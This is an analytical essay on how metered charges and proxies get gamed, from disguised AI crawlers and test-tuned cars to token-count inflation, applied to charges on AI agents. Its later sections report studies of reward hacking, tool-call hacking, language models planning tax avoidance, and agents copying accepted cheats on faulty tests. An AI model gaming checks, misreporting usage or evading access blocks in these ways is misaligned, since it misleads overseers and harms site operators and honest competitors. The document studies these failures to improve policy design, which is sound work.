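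A month later, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of using disguised crawlers on sites that had blocked its declared ones. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, with instructions for all bots to stay away. When Cloudflare staff asked Perplexity about these sites, Perplexity gave detailed answers. Cloudflare reported that after a block, requests came from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser, using changing addresses outside Perplexity's published range. It estimated 3 to 6 million such requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million declared ones. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped when a site refused it.

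A Perplexity spokesperson called the report a sales pitch. The company said Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from BrowserBase, an outside browser service, for Perplexity's. It also argued that an agent fetching a page at a user's request isn't a crawler and should have the same access as the user.

Cloudflare sells protection against bots, so it had a commercial interest in accusing Perplexity. Its test is fairly good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages from sites that had refused it access, but the estimate of daily requests depends on attributing those requests to Perplexity, which is disputed. The sites were also blocking crawlers rather than charging them, and operators have less reason to hide their crawlers from a charge of a fraction of a cent than from a complete ban.

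Perplexity also argues that fetching a page on a user's behalf isn't crawling. If so, a charge on crawlers doesn't cover these fetches, and a company can reduce its bill by fetching pages when users ask instead of in advance, even though the website may serve just as many pages.

### Chips designed around a threshold

A ban that applies above a threshold resembles a charge that jumps from zero to an unaffordable level, and US export controls on AI chips work this way. In October 2022, the US government began requiring a license to sell a chip to China if the chip reached thresholds for both computing speed and the rate at which it exchanged data with other chips. The second threshold was 600 gigabytes per second, the rate of Nvidia's A100. Within about a month, Nvidia was offering the A800, which had the same computing speed but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia later made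 a similar version of its faster H100, called the H800. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

A year later, the government dropped the data-exchange limit and tightened the limits on computing performance. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had only about 15% of the H100's computing performance but could read its memory faster. Memory speed often determines how quickly a chip can generate text, so the H20 was still useful for running models, but much less useful for training them. In April 2025, the government required a license for the H20 too.

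The second set of limits worked better than the first, because Nvidia had to cut far more from the H20 than from the A800. In both cases, though, it reduced what the rule measured and kept as much as it could of what customers wanted.

### Which frictions also apply to software agents

The carbon studies cover factories and power plants, so applying their findings to software agents requires inference. Most of the costs that kept European industry in place look small for an agent's operator. A request and its answer are usually a few kilobytes of text, so sending them abroad costs almost nothing. Switching providers may take an engineer a day. If that day costs $1,000 and the switch saves $10 a day, it pays for itself in 100 days, whereas a new steelworks has to recover billions. Modest price differences that didn't lead companies to relocate factories could therefore lead operators to send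 requests abroad.

Moving an activity can still be difficult, because privacy laws and contracts keep certain data in one country and large datasets are slow to transfer. The best models come from a few companies, so an operator that needs one can't avoid a charge that those companies pay on every sale. Such a charge is harder to avoid for difficult work than for routine work, which many models can do.

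Data centers are about as hard to move as factories. If the uncharged servers are full, new customers raise the price there, and some of the existing users move to the charged servers. Total computing hardly changes in the short run, but customers who owe the charge have swapped servers with customers who don't. Over several years, companies can build new data centers where the charge doesn't apply.

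The western power grid is probably a better guide to an agent's requests than European steel is. In both cases, the product is nearly interchangeable, it costs little to send over a shared network, and there are uncharged customers to swap with.

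## Changing the reading instead of the activity

An operator can also keep an activity as it is and change what the meter records. Few meters cover an activity completely. Some test a sample under fixed conditions, so an operator can tune the activity to the test. Others take readings at set times and miss what happens in between. Many depend on how someone labels the activity or on what the payer reports.

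### Cars tuned to the test

In 2007, the EU announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of the new cars each manufacturer sells, and began enforcing it in 2012. Carmakers that left their cars unchanged would have owed an average fine of 1,250 euros per car. Several countries also began taxing cars by their emissions. These policies all used an official rating from a laboratory test in which a professional driver took the car through a fixed series of speeds on rollers.

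Carmakers paid the testing laboratories, and the rules didn't expressly forbid submitting modified cars. According to press and industry accounts, carmakers taped over seams, removed side mirrors and overinflated the tires. They could also tune an engine to run efficiently at the test speeds. Much of this was avoidance rather than evasion, unlike Volkswagen's software, which switched on the full pollution controls when it detected an emissions test.

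Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the ratings with the fuel that cars burned on the road. They used records from a Dutch fuel-card company, whose customers swipe a card at the pump and type in their odometer reading. Dividing the fuel bought by the distance since the last visit gives the car's actual consumption. After removing unreliable entries, they had 24 million refuelings by 266,000 drivers. They measured the gap as

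(on-road consumption − official rating) / official rating.

The gap between rated and actual fuel use was around 12% for the oldest cars in the data and almost 55% for 2014 models. Between the 2006 and 2014 models, the average rating fell from 6.2 liters per 100 kilometers to less than 4, but the 2014 cars actually used about 5.9. About 65% of the improvement in the ratings since the policies began did not reflect lower actual fuel use. The gap grew for all ten of the most common makes.

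Most of these drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so the size of the gap may differ for other people, but that wouldn't explain why it grew. Changes in the mix of models, the distance driven or the age of the cars wouldn't explain the growth either, since the gap still rose by 34 to 41 percentage points in analyses that adjusted for different combinations of these. The gap also didn't grow faster for diesels, as it should have if drivers had become careless as their cars became more efficient. The policies covered every carmaker at about the same time, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison, so the evidence for gaming is mainly the timing and the known loopholes.

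The gap varied between models about as much as before, so the ratings may still have ranked cars fairly well, like the old US ratings discussed earlier. But the EU set its limit in terms of the rating itself, so an error that lowered every car's rating by a similar percentage greatly weakened the limit.

### Buyers gained and the climate lost

Car buyers saw the same ratings. Someone who believes a false rating may buy a car that costs more to run than expected, or buy a car when they otherwise wouldn't. Gaming also affects prices. If there is no policy to avoid, a carmaker can charge more for a car that looks efficient, so buyers may overpay for the car as well as spend more than expected on running it. When there is a policy, gaming saves the carmaker some of the cost of complying, and part of that saving reaches buyers as lower prices.

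In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations of the European car market, the benefit to buyers from lower prices was roughly ten times the loss from mistaken choices over a wide range of assumptions. Buyers gained overall even when they fully believed the misleading ratings.

This result leaves out effects on the climate. At $40 per ton of carbon dioxide, the difference between the apparent and actual cuts in emissions was worth $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Gaming can benefit society as a whole only if the policy was already too strict.

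If the same holds for AI services, customers will have no reason to object when a provider under-reports its taxed activity, because the provider can then offer lower prices. Honest competitors will lose business to it. In the car simulations, the policy roughly tripled a single carmaker's gain from gaming when all the others stayed honest.

### Polluting between readings

Many US air monitors have measured particles only every sixth day, on a fixed calendar. Suppose a plant that normally emits 10 tons a day emits 5 on the monitored day and 11 on each of the other five. The readings fall by 50%, but the plant still emits 60 tons every six days.

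*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare monitored and unmonitored days around these sites, and found significantly worse air on the unmonitored days. The difference was 1.6%, according to Slashdot's press account, *Poorly Devised Regulation Lets Firms Pollute With Abandon* (2021). Where agencies retired a monitor, pollution on the former monitoring days promptly rose to match the other days, which makes a coincidence unlikely.

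An average of 1.6% is small, but it covers all particles in the air, including those from sources that nobody can reschedule. Zou found that the drop on monitored days was largest when pollution was high and a city risked breaking the standard. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests local governments helped coordinate the cuts. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the study, the counties with the largest differences tended to have a lot of mining and wood-product manufacturing.

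Whoever runs the monitor can also skip a reading. State and local agencies run many of the air-quality monitors and face consequences if the air is too dirty, but they are usually allowed to miss up to a quarter of the required readings. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou) checked whether monitors tended to shut down on days when the local government had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on such days. Among more than 1,300 monitors across the country, the paper found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas.

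The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general reported in September 2025 that soot rose by about 4% when some daily monitors were down, and by 9% at sites that sample every third day (summarized in Oil and Gas Watch's *EPA study*, 2026). Those averages alone don't establish intent, because the same weather could both worsen the air and disable equipment.

### Making a gas in order to destroy it

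A reading can be accurate and still not measure an improvement. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, factories in developing countries could earn carbon credits by destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that is a by-product of making a common refrigerant. Each credit stood for a ton of carbon dioxide, and destroying a ton of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits. At 10 euros a credit, that came to 117,000 euros, far more than it cost to burn the gas.

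A refrigerant factory has some control over how much HFC-23 it makes as a by-product. Suppose a factory produces 10,000 tons of refrigerant a year and can set its process to make HFC-23 equal to either 1.5% or 3% of that output. The higher rate yields an extra 150 tons of the gas, and destroying it earns credits worth 17.6 million euros. Without the credits, the factory would have had no reason to make those 150 tons. Ethereum's refunds for deleting stored data similarly gave users a reason to store data just so they could delete it later.

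The rules limited how much gas each factory could claim credits for, but they didn't remove the incentive. Lambert Schneider, who evaluated the projects in 2011, found two factories that made less HFC-23 during periods when they couldn't earn credits for it. Buyers used the credits to justify their own emissions, so a credit for gas that wouldn't otherwise have existed raised total emissions. The EU stopped accepting HFC-23 credits in its carbon market in 2013.

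### Declared emissions and audits

If only the payer knows how much it emits, the charge has to rely on what the payer declares. Cremer and Gahvari (2002), in *Imperfect observability of emissions and second-best emission and output taxes*, model a firm that owes a tax t on each unit of emissions and hides a share v of them. The firm also faces an expected fine of f per unit of emissions, which reflects both the chance of an audit and the size of the penalty. The fine rises more and more steeply as the firm hides more. Its effective tax is

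θ = t(1 − v) + f.

The firm hides emissions until hiding a little more would add as much to the expected fine as it saves in tax. It then cuts its real emissions only as far as is worthwhile at the rate θ, which is lower than t.

In the search index example, suppose the charge is 4 cents per request and the expected fine is 4v² cents. The operator does best by hiding half of its requests. It then pays 2 cents per request in charges and expects to pay 1 cent in fines, so the 4-cent charge has the same effect as a 3-cent charge. With the demand assumed earlier, the agent sends 700 requests instead of 1,000, and the operator declares 350. Declared requests fall by 65% and real requests by 30%.

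Doubling the expected fine for any given amount of hiding would raise the effective charge to 3.5 cents. Raising the charge itself to about 5.2 cents would do the same, but the operator would then hide about 65% of its requests. Cremer and Gahvari show that a government can reach any given effective tax with different combinations of tax rate and expected fine.

They also find that the best effective tax is always below the full harm, because audits use resources that have other uses. A tax on the firm's products, which are easier to observe, should make up part of the shortfall. For an AI service, that could mean taxing its sales as well as the activity it declares.

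The model assumes that an audit reveals a firm's true emissions, but auditors of AI services would sometimes have only the provider's own records to check.

### Agents that learned to time their income

Software can learn to exploit timing without being told to avoid tax. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) used reinforcement learning to train agents in a simulated economy, where they gathered wood and stone, traded and built houses. Training rewarded the agents for having more money and doing less work. Each simulation had ten tax periods, and another learning system, the planner, set the income tax rates at the start of each period.

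The agents learned to alternate between high and low incomes. The most skilled agent paid less tax in total than it would have if it had earned the same amount evenly. Alternating lowers the total when the tax rate falls as income rises. Suppose the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins in a period and 10% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 in tax. If it earns 200 in one period and nothing in the other, it pays 50.

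If the rates were reversed, with 10% on the first 100 coins and 40% above that, alternating would raise the tax from 20 coins to 50. Consistent with this, Zheng and colleagues saw no such behavior in the 2021 version of the paper under a schedule modeled on US federal income tax, whose rates rise with income.

The agents couldn't lie about their incomes. They actually moved work from one period to another, and the planner's tax schedules still performed well. In the 2020 experiments, the planner's schedule scored 16% higher than the next best one on equality multiplied by productivity. But these economies had only four to ten agents, and the tax was meant to redistribute income, not to correct a harm.

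The same arithmetic applies to a charge on an agent's requests. If the rate falls with volume, an agent can save money by bunching its requests into one billing period. If the charge starts only above a threshold, the agent can save money by spreading its requests across several periods. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to spread out their activity in a similar way to stay under safety limits, for instance by slowing a burst of transactions just enough to avoid an automatic halt.

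Later simulations have used language models as the taxpayers:

- Karten, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Economist*, simulated up to 100 workers with a small language model and reported no tax gaming. Apart from voting on the tax planner in some runs, the workers could choose only how many hours to work, so this says little about what a more capable agent with more options would do.
- Lazebnik and Shami (2025), in *Investigating Tax Evasion Emergence*, combined language models with reinforcement learning and didn't tell the agents that evasion was possible. Some evaded anyway. How soon and how much they did so depended on their assigned personalities, the chance of enforcement and how well the government seemed to spend the money. Language models have read a great deal about tax evasion, however, so the agents may have been repeating human behavior they already knew about.
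- Bhattacharya (2025), in *Discovering and Detecting Tax Avoidance Using Natural Language Processing and Coevolutionary Algorithms*, set a language model that planned transactions against another that looked for signs of avoidance. The planner had the explicit goal of reducing both tax and suspicion. It consistently found a known US avoidance scheme and then more effective variants of it. The auditor adapted, the planner changed its methods, and the advantage swung back and forth.

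Bhattacharya's result is the most relevant to an operator that deliberately asks an agent to cut a bill. It suggests that an agent can find variants of a scheme that the people who wrote the detection rules hadn't thought of, at least in a simplified tax network.

### One text, several token counts

A provider can usually split the same text into tokens in more than one way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much, while the customer sees the same word.

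A provider that inflates the count can also undercut an honest one. If it advertises a 20% lower price per token but reports 25% more tokens, it earns the same for each answer and attracts more customers.

If the provider has to publish the probability the model gave to each token, an implausible split would stand out. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. But a provider doesn't need the longest one. The paper's simple method splits a few tokens, runs the model once to check whether the result is plausible, and reports the true split if it isn't.

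In a test on 600 prompts, with the models set to produce fairly varied text, the method overcharged by up to 11.2% with a small Llama model when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens. Under two stricter settings, the figure fell to 1.8% and 0.28%. The extra revenue was well above the cost of the check. The test measured how much a dishonest provider could overcharge and is not evidence that any provider does.

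Artola Velasco and colleagues then prove which prices would remove the incentive. They assume that each token has a price and that the bill is the sum of those prices:

1. If two splits of the same text cost different amounts, a provider that generated the cheaper one gains by reporting the dearer one. All splits of a text must therefore cost the same.
2. One possible split is into single characters, because the vocabulary includes every character as a token.
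3. The token "Dam" must therefore cost as much as "D", "a" and "m" together, and the price of any text is the sum of the prices of its characters.

If every character costs the same, the only such price is a flat rate per character. To keep its average profit margin, a provider could set this rate by multiplying its token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and one token for every four characters, the rate would be $2.50 per million characters.

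A provider taxed on tokens could report fewer by falsely claiming to have split the text into longer tokens, or by redesigning its vocabulary so that the same text takes fewer tokens. Charging by the character prevents both, because the number of characters doesn't depend on how the provider splits the text.

Characters are a worse proxy for electricity than tokens, because computing costs depend on tokens. In the tests, a provider that switched to charging by the character would have lost money on about 6% to 8% of the small Llama model's answers, typically those in languages other than English, which need more tokens per character. A base that is harder to misreport may therefore track the harm less closely. Customers can also count only the characters that the provider shows them. Many models generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and customers who pay for it still have to trust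 the provider's count. Even for visible text, the provider could earn more by making the model wordier.

### Rewording text to lower the ingestion fee

Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee for adding text to a shared database that depends largely on how similar the new text is to verified entries. The following hypothetical example uses invented numbers to illustrate how an agent could respond.

Suppose the fee for each passage is 10 cents multiplied by its similarity score, and the database quotes the fee before the agent commits. An agent has 1,000 passages that repeat what the database already contains, each with a score of 0.95. Submitting them unchanged would cost $95. Instead, the agent writes 20 versions of each passage, at a tenth of a cent each, and submits the one with the lowest quote. If this lowers the average score to 0.40, the agent pays $40 in fees and $20 for the rewriting,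 saving $35.

The database still receives 1,000 redundant passages, but the recorded average similarity of new text has fallen from 95% to 40%, as it would if agents had started contributing new information. The database also had to calculate 20,000 quotes instead of 1,000, so the fee has added to the computing load it was supposed to reduce.

Simple synonyms might not achieve this, because the proposed score compares meaning as well as wording. The agent would probably have to do more, such as padding a passage with unrelated material or adding a detail that no stored entry mentions. Unless someone checked it, an invented detail would work as well as a true one, and it would leave the database worse than plain duplicates would.

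The harm from rewording depends on how the database finds passages. If it answers queries with the same similarity score that sets the fee, a passage reworded enough to look new will also come up less often beside the entries it duplicates. Avoiding the fee would then reduce the damage to retrieval, although the passage would still take up space and might turn up in answers to unrelated questions. If the fee and the search use different scores, the agent can lower the score used for the fee while the one used for search stays high, and its duplicates will crowd the results as before.

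The agent may not need to reword anything, because the proposal compares new text only with verified entries. An agent with one new fact could submit 1,000 copies before anyone verifies the first, and each copy would qualify for the low fee.

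## What stronger optimization changes

Most of the evidence so far comes from people and firms. It is probably a good guide to the kinds of avoidance to expect from AI agents, since trading bots and simulated taxpayers have found similar ones. It is less reliable for predicting how much avoidance to expect, because some limits on human avoidance hardly apply to agents.

### What holds people back

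*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports that many US tax lawyers charge more than $1,000 an hour. Writing out and checking each of 36 known tax-minimization schemes took at least nine hours of expert time, even though public sources had already outlined the schemes. At $1,000 an hour, each scheme would cost at least $9,000, and a firm that stood to save $2,000 a year would be unlikely to pay that. If an agent could do the same work for $20 of computing, the firm would recover the cost within four days.

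People who can afford tax advice seem to use it. Chetty (2009) notes that the taxable income that high earners report is very sensitive to the tax rate, partly because of avoidance and evasion.

Attention is also scarce. A minute of thought from an engineer paid $60 an hour costs $1, so a trick that saves 4 cents per request is worth a minute only if it works at least 25 times. An agent can compare prices before every call it makes, at little extra cost.

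Many people also pay taxes that they could probably get away with not paying. This is partly because employers report wages to the government, but honesty and habit seem to matter too. An agent has no such honesty or habits unless it acquired them in training.

### Why cheaper avoidance changes the best rate

Economists summarize how people respond to an income tax in one number, the elasticity of taxable income. It is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share of each extra dollar that people keep rises by 1%. *The Optimal Elasticity of Taxable Income* (Slemrod and Kopczuk, 2002) points out that this number depends on tax rules and enforcement as well as people's preferences, so a government can partly choose it.

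In the paper's main example, the government taxes a share γ of what people spend and exempts the rest. People respond to a higher rate by buying more of the exempt goods. Under the paper's assumptions, the elasticity, adjusted for the effect of the tax on people's overall income, is 1 − γ. Taxing 60% of spending gives an elasticity of 0.4, and taxing 90% gives 0.1. A tax that covers more goods costs more to administer, so the government has to choose the coverage and the rate together.

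If broad coverage becomes more expensive to maintain, the best policy in this model covers less and redistributes less. Agents that keep finding new uncharged activities would raise that expense. But Slemrod and Kopczuk warn against treating the existing elasticity as fixed, because a government that sees a strong response may cut its rate when it would do better to close the exemptions and raise the rate.

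The US tax reform of 1986 may be an example of rules changing how strongly taxpayers respond to tax rates. It lowered rates, broadened the base and restricted tax shelters. Estimates of the elasticity of taxable income were higher in studies of that reform than in studies of the 1990 and 1993 rate changes. Slemrod and Kopczuk suggest that the reform itself may have lowered the elasticity, although differences in method could explain part of the gap.

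In the search-index example, suppose better agents raise the diversion ratio from 0.5 to 0.6. By the second-best formula, the best charge falls from 1 cent to 0.4 cents. If the regulator leaves the charge at 1 cent, it produces a net loss of 10 cents instead of a net gain of 50 cents. Reducing the ratio to one-third, perhaps by making crawling harder, would have been worth 150 cents at the old ratio and is worth 192 cents at the new one. Better agents therefore lower the best charge if nothing else changes, but they also increase the value of reducing diversion.

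Research on taxes helps only a little in estimating such ratios. Looking back on the literature, Kopczuk thinks it still doesn't deal adequately with interactions between tax bases.

### Rewarding only some of what people value

AI researchers have studied a more extreme version of the problem, in which an agent only maximizes an incomplete objective. Suppose an agent's searches and a website's human readers share 100 units of server capacity, with a units going to the searches and b to the readers, so that a + b = 100. The total value to people is √a + √b, but the agent's reward depends only on a.

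| Capacity for searches (a) | Capacity for readers (b) | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 14.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

An agent that starts from the first row and stops halfway down the table does some good. If it keeps optimizing the same reward, it takes all the capacity from the readers and leaves people worse off than they were at the start.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves this for any number of attributes. If the agent settles on a final state, each attribute missing from its reward is at its minimum there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the agent could score higher by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute, so it would not have settled.

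The result rests on four assumptions:

- People always prefer more of each attribute.
- All the attributes draw on a shared limit, so the agent can get more of one by giving up some of another.
- Each attribute has a floor.
- The agent keeps going until it reaches the highest reward available.

How bad the outcome gets depends on how low the missing attribute can fall. In the example, readers can't have less than zero capacity, so the value never falls below 10. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a missing attribute can fall far enough, the agent will eventually push total value below any given level. The proof also assumes that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when each attribute becomes steadily less valuable, relative to the resources it uses, as its amount grows.

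An agent that faces a charge has a task to finish, and the charge only adds to the cost of one way of doing it. An operator with a $40 bill has no reason to spend more than $40 on avoiding it, and once the bill is zero, the charge provides no further incentive. The harm from avoidance has no such limit, because a cost-minimizing agent would save $1 in charges even if doing so caused $100 of damage to someone else.

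The theorem may fit the agent's task better than the charge. An agent told to answer as many questions as possible would put pressure on uncharged websites even if requests were free. Charging for requests makes the agent account for one harm, but the theorem still applies if the agent's objective omits even one valued attribute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that a person can keep benefiting by repeatedly changing which attributes the agent's reward includes. This works if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions. An agent can change its methods during a single task, while a legislature may take years to revise a tax.

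### Counting everything at the wrong rates

The philosopher Neth objected that this model covers only rewards that omit something people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies agents that value every attribute people value but weight them differently. In the server example, suppose the agent earns 2 points per unit for searches and 1 per unit for readers. It gains a point for each unit it moves from readers to searches, so it again gives the readers nothing.

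Cross and colleagues study states in which no attribute can increase without another decreasing. They prove that, when the possible states are bounded, each of these states is one that an agent will aim for under some set of preferences that rises with every attribute. If people regard one of these states as a disaster, some agent that cares about all the right things will still aim for it.

They also treat the strength of optimization explicitly. In one version, the probability that the agent brings about state x is proportional to

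p(x)·e^(k·g(x)),

where p(x) is the state's initial probability, g(x) is the agent's value for it and k is the agent's optimizing power. Their example is a railway junction with four possible settings of the switches, worth 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0 to people. The last one makes two trains crash. The agent agrees with people about the other three but values the crash at 1. If all four settings start out equally likely, the probability of a crash is 25% at k = 0, 31% at k = 1 and 70% at k = 10. At k = 100 it is almost 100%.

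Cross and colleagues show that such mistaken values can exist, but not that training is likely to produce them, and they describe some of their constructions as unnatural. There is less doubt that mispriced charges on a proxy can exist, since attackers have already exploited Ethereum's underpriced operations.

### A proxy that fits only ordinary behavior

AI researchers use the term reward hacking for scoring well on a stated objective while failing at the intended one. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines it relative to a base policy, meaning some ordinary way of behaving. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true objective under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when an agent optimized for the proxy does worse on the true objective than the base policy did.

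One of their tests simulates traffic with a few self-driving cars. The true objective is to minimize everyone's total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. With ordinary human driving, a higher average speed goes with shorter commutes. But cars trained to raise the average speed blocked the on-ramps, which kept the highway moving and left other drivers stuck. The score for commuting time was about 25 times worse than with ordinary driving. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a proxy that put the cost of insulin first made the score for patients' health about eight times worse.

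Laidlaw and colleagues also derive a limit on how badly a proxy can mislead. Let r be its correlation with the true objective under the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

where χ² measures how far the agent's behavior departs from the base policy and is zero if they are the same. Take a correlation of 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2. If χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 1.7. If χ² is 25, the lower limit is slightly below zero, so the formula no longer guarantees any improvement.

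A measured base's high R² in past data may not hold under a stronger optimizer, which can move further from the behavior that produced the fit. In the traffic simulation, penalizing departures from ordinary behavior during training prevented the failure and produced better results than ordinary driving.

Few of the human cases count as reward hacking by this definition. Charlottesville's charge per bag, for example, still slightly reduced the total amount of garbage.

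### What current agents have done

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested whether language models can plan tax avoidance. For each of their 36 schemes, they gave two models from 2024 the relevant laws, a taxpayer's circumstances and a goal taken from the scheme, and a tax expert graded the results. OpenAI's o1-preview produced 11 strategies that fully worked, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 7.

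One of o1-preview's strategies appears to be new. The taxpayer holds most of an investment fund that makes two opposite bets. The fund closes the losing bet first, and the taxpayer deducts most of the loss. Other investors then put in more money, so most of the taxable gain goes to them when the fund closes the winning bet later that year.

The models were worse at recognizing failure. In another test, Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed one step in each known scheme so that it couldn't work. Three models from 2025 each still judged 12 to 20 of the 36 broken schemes potentially viable. That would be a serious weakness in a tax adviser, whose client may wait years for a court ruling, but it matters less when an agent tries to cut a metered bill, because the next bill shows what worked. Much stronger models are also available now.

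*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) tested learning from this kind of feedback. The researchers rebuilt 32 real regulations as simulations, leaving out the amendments that had closed known loopholes. One model read the rules and the scoring method and proposed plans, and another simulated the results. Reinforcement learning then favored the plans that scored well. Whenever a loophole worked, the researchers banned it and continued. The first model was never told to look for loopholes, but it rediscovered 61% of the historical ones.

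Training contributed only part of this. The same model, sampled as many times without training or any list of bans, found 54%. The original loopholes are also public, so the model may have remembered some of them. Whether it did makes little difference to an operator's bill, because a remembered loophole saves as much money as a new one.

Agents trained to do research have also learned to make tool calls that serve no purpose. *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls this tool-call hacking. The paper's comparison agent earned rewards for correctly formatted steps and correct answers. After training with several search tools, it made 94.6% of its calls to one, web search, and almost stopped opening the pages it found.

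That concentration could reflect a preference for the most useful tool. In a more informative test, Ma and colleagues replaced the text returned by a tool with the single word "content". The agent often carried on as if it had found the information it wanted. They print only one short example but report seeing the same behavior consistently. If it is common, the number of searches is a poor measure of how much evidence an agent has used, and a discount for checking sources could lead the agent to run checks and ignore the results.

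### How one agent's trick reaches the others

When one agent finds a way around a charge, other agents that share a record of its work can copy the method immediately, whereas a person might keep it secret or sell it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how cheating spreads among agents solving programming problems that each included one faulty test. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade writing code specifically to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

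Working alone, 7% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but a single accepted cheat also raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% for another OpenAI model.

Agents copied a cheat much more often when it was marked as accepted. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. But agents also learned a working method from the example. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents that saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

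Memory also seems to matter. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. The difference nearly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes.

A billing system that accepts a misleadingly low count might encourage agents to copy the trick in the same way, but this is an inference from experiments on programming tasks. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and cheating was the only way to pass every test. An agent facing a charge can usually pay it and still finish its work, so it has less reason to copy the trick. But lawful avoidance breaks no instruction, so the agent also has less reason to refuse.

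### Agents that refuse

Training can also make an agent more scrupulous than a firm. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, and in all 84 cases where it saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test. Such an agent might refuse to misreport usage or disguise a crawler, even if the firm employing it would have done so itself.

This restraint varies between models and perhaps between settings. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

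The cheating in Vaid's experiments also broke an explicit rule. Liu and colleagues found that models mainly refused openly harmful requests and rarely objected when the task was described as ordinary optimization. Trained norms may therefore restrain evasion better than avoidance. Packing ten questions into one request or moving to an untaxed server looks like good engineering, and an agent may have no information showing that it defeats the purpose of a charge.

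Operators can also choose their agents. If one agent declines to use some method of lowering the charge and another will use it, an operator that cares mainly about cost will prefer the second. The first agent's refusal then lowers total harm only if operators keep using that agent.

### An experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have charged language-model agents on a proxy and then measured the harm that the charge missed. The closest experiments charge agents for the harm itself.

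*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a simulation in which each agent pays for a share of the harm expected from its interactions. Raising that share hardly changed how harmful the interactions were, but it lowered welfare, which became negative when agents paid for all of the expected harm. This may reflect the simulation more than the effect of charges in general, because its agents don't seem to adapt their behavior. In another scenario, agents stayed just within the rules' limits. Activity and welfare were the highest of any scenario, but harm was too high for any run to meet the paper's safety criteria.

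*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) reports a better result from a simulated economy of farming and fishing. When agents bore a quarter of the social costs they caused, the equilibrium moved from pure self-interest to more balanced strategies, and the economy kept both activities instead of collapsing into one. But the simulation could calculate those costs exactly, so the measured base matched the harm and agents had no gap to exploit.

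The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give agents research questions, charge them a fee for each search request, let them crawl copies of websites for free, and count the crawls as the fee rises. Repeating this with weaker and stronger models would show whether the diversion ratio grows with capability.

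## Ways to repair the charge

If a meter measured the harm itself, an agent would gain nothing by causing more harm per charged unit. Sweden has come close to this for one kind of air pollution.

### Metering the harm

Since 1992, Sweden has charged for the nitrogen oxides emitted by large boilers, gas turbines and stationary engines. These gases worsen air quality and acidify lakes. Emissions depend on how the fuel burns as well as how much is used, so they are measured continuously at each plant. The rate was 40 kronor per kilogram until 2008 and has been 50 (roughly $5) since.

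The plants get nearly all of the money back, in proportion to the useful energy they produce. Höglund-Isaksson and Sterner (2010), in *Innovation effects of the Swedish NOx charge*, explain that this made a high rate politically acceptable and protected the charged plants from smaller, uncharged competitors. In 2024, the refund was 8.61 kronor per megawatt-hour, so a plant's net payment in kronor was

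50 × (kilograms emitted) − 8.61 × (megawatt-hours produced).

If two plants each produce 100,000 megawatt-hours, and one emits 10 tons while the other emits 30, the first receives 361,000 kronor and the second pays 639,000. Both save almost 50 kronor for each kilogram they cut, because a plant's own emissions hardly affect its refund. Even an owner with 12% of total output, the largest share anyone had held by 2008, would keep 88% of the incentive.

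Emissions per unit of energy have fallen by about 57%, according to *Kväveoxidavgiften* (2025), the annual results from the environmental agency Naturvårdsverket. The 1992 figures come from the agency's earlier statistics.

| | 1992 | 2007 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants charged | 124 | 264 | 288 |
| Useful energy (gigawatt-hours) | 37,465 | 66,439 | 65,217 |
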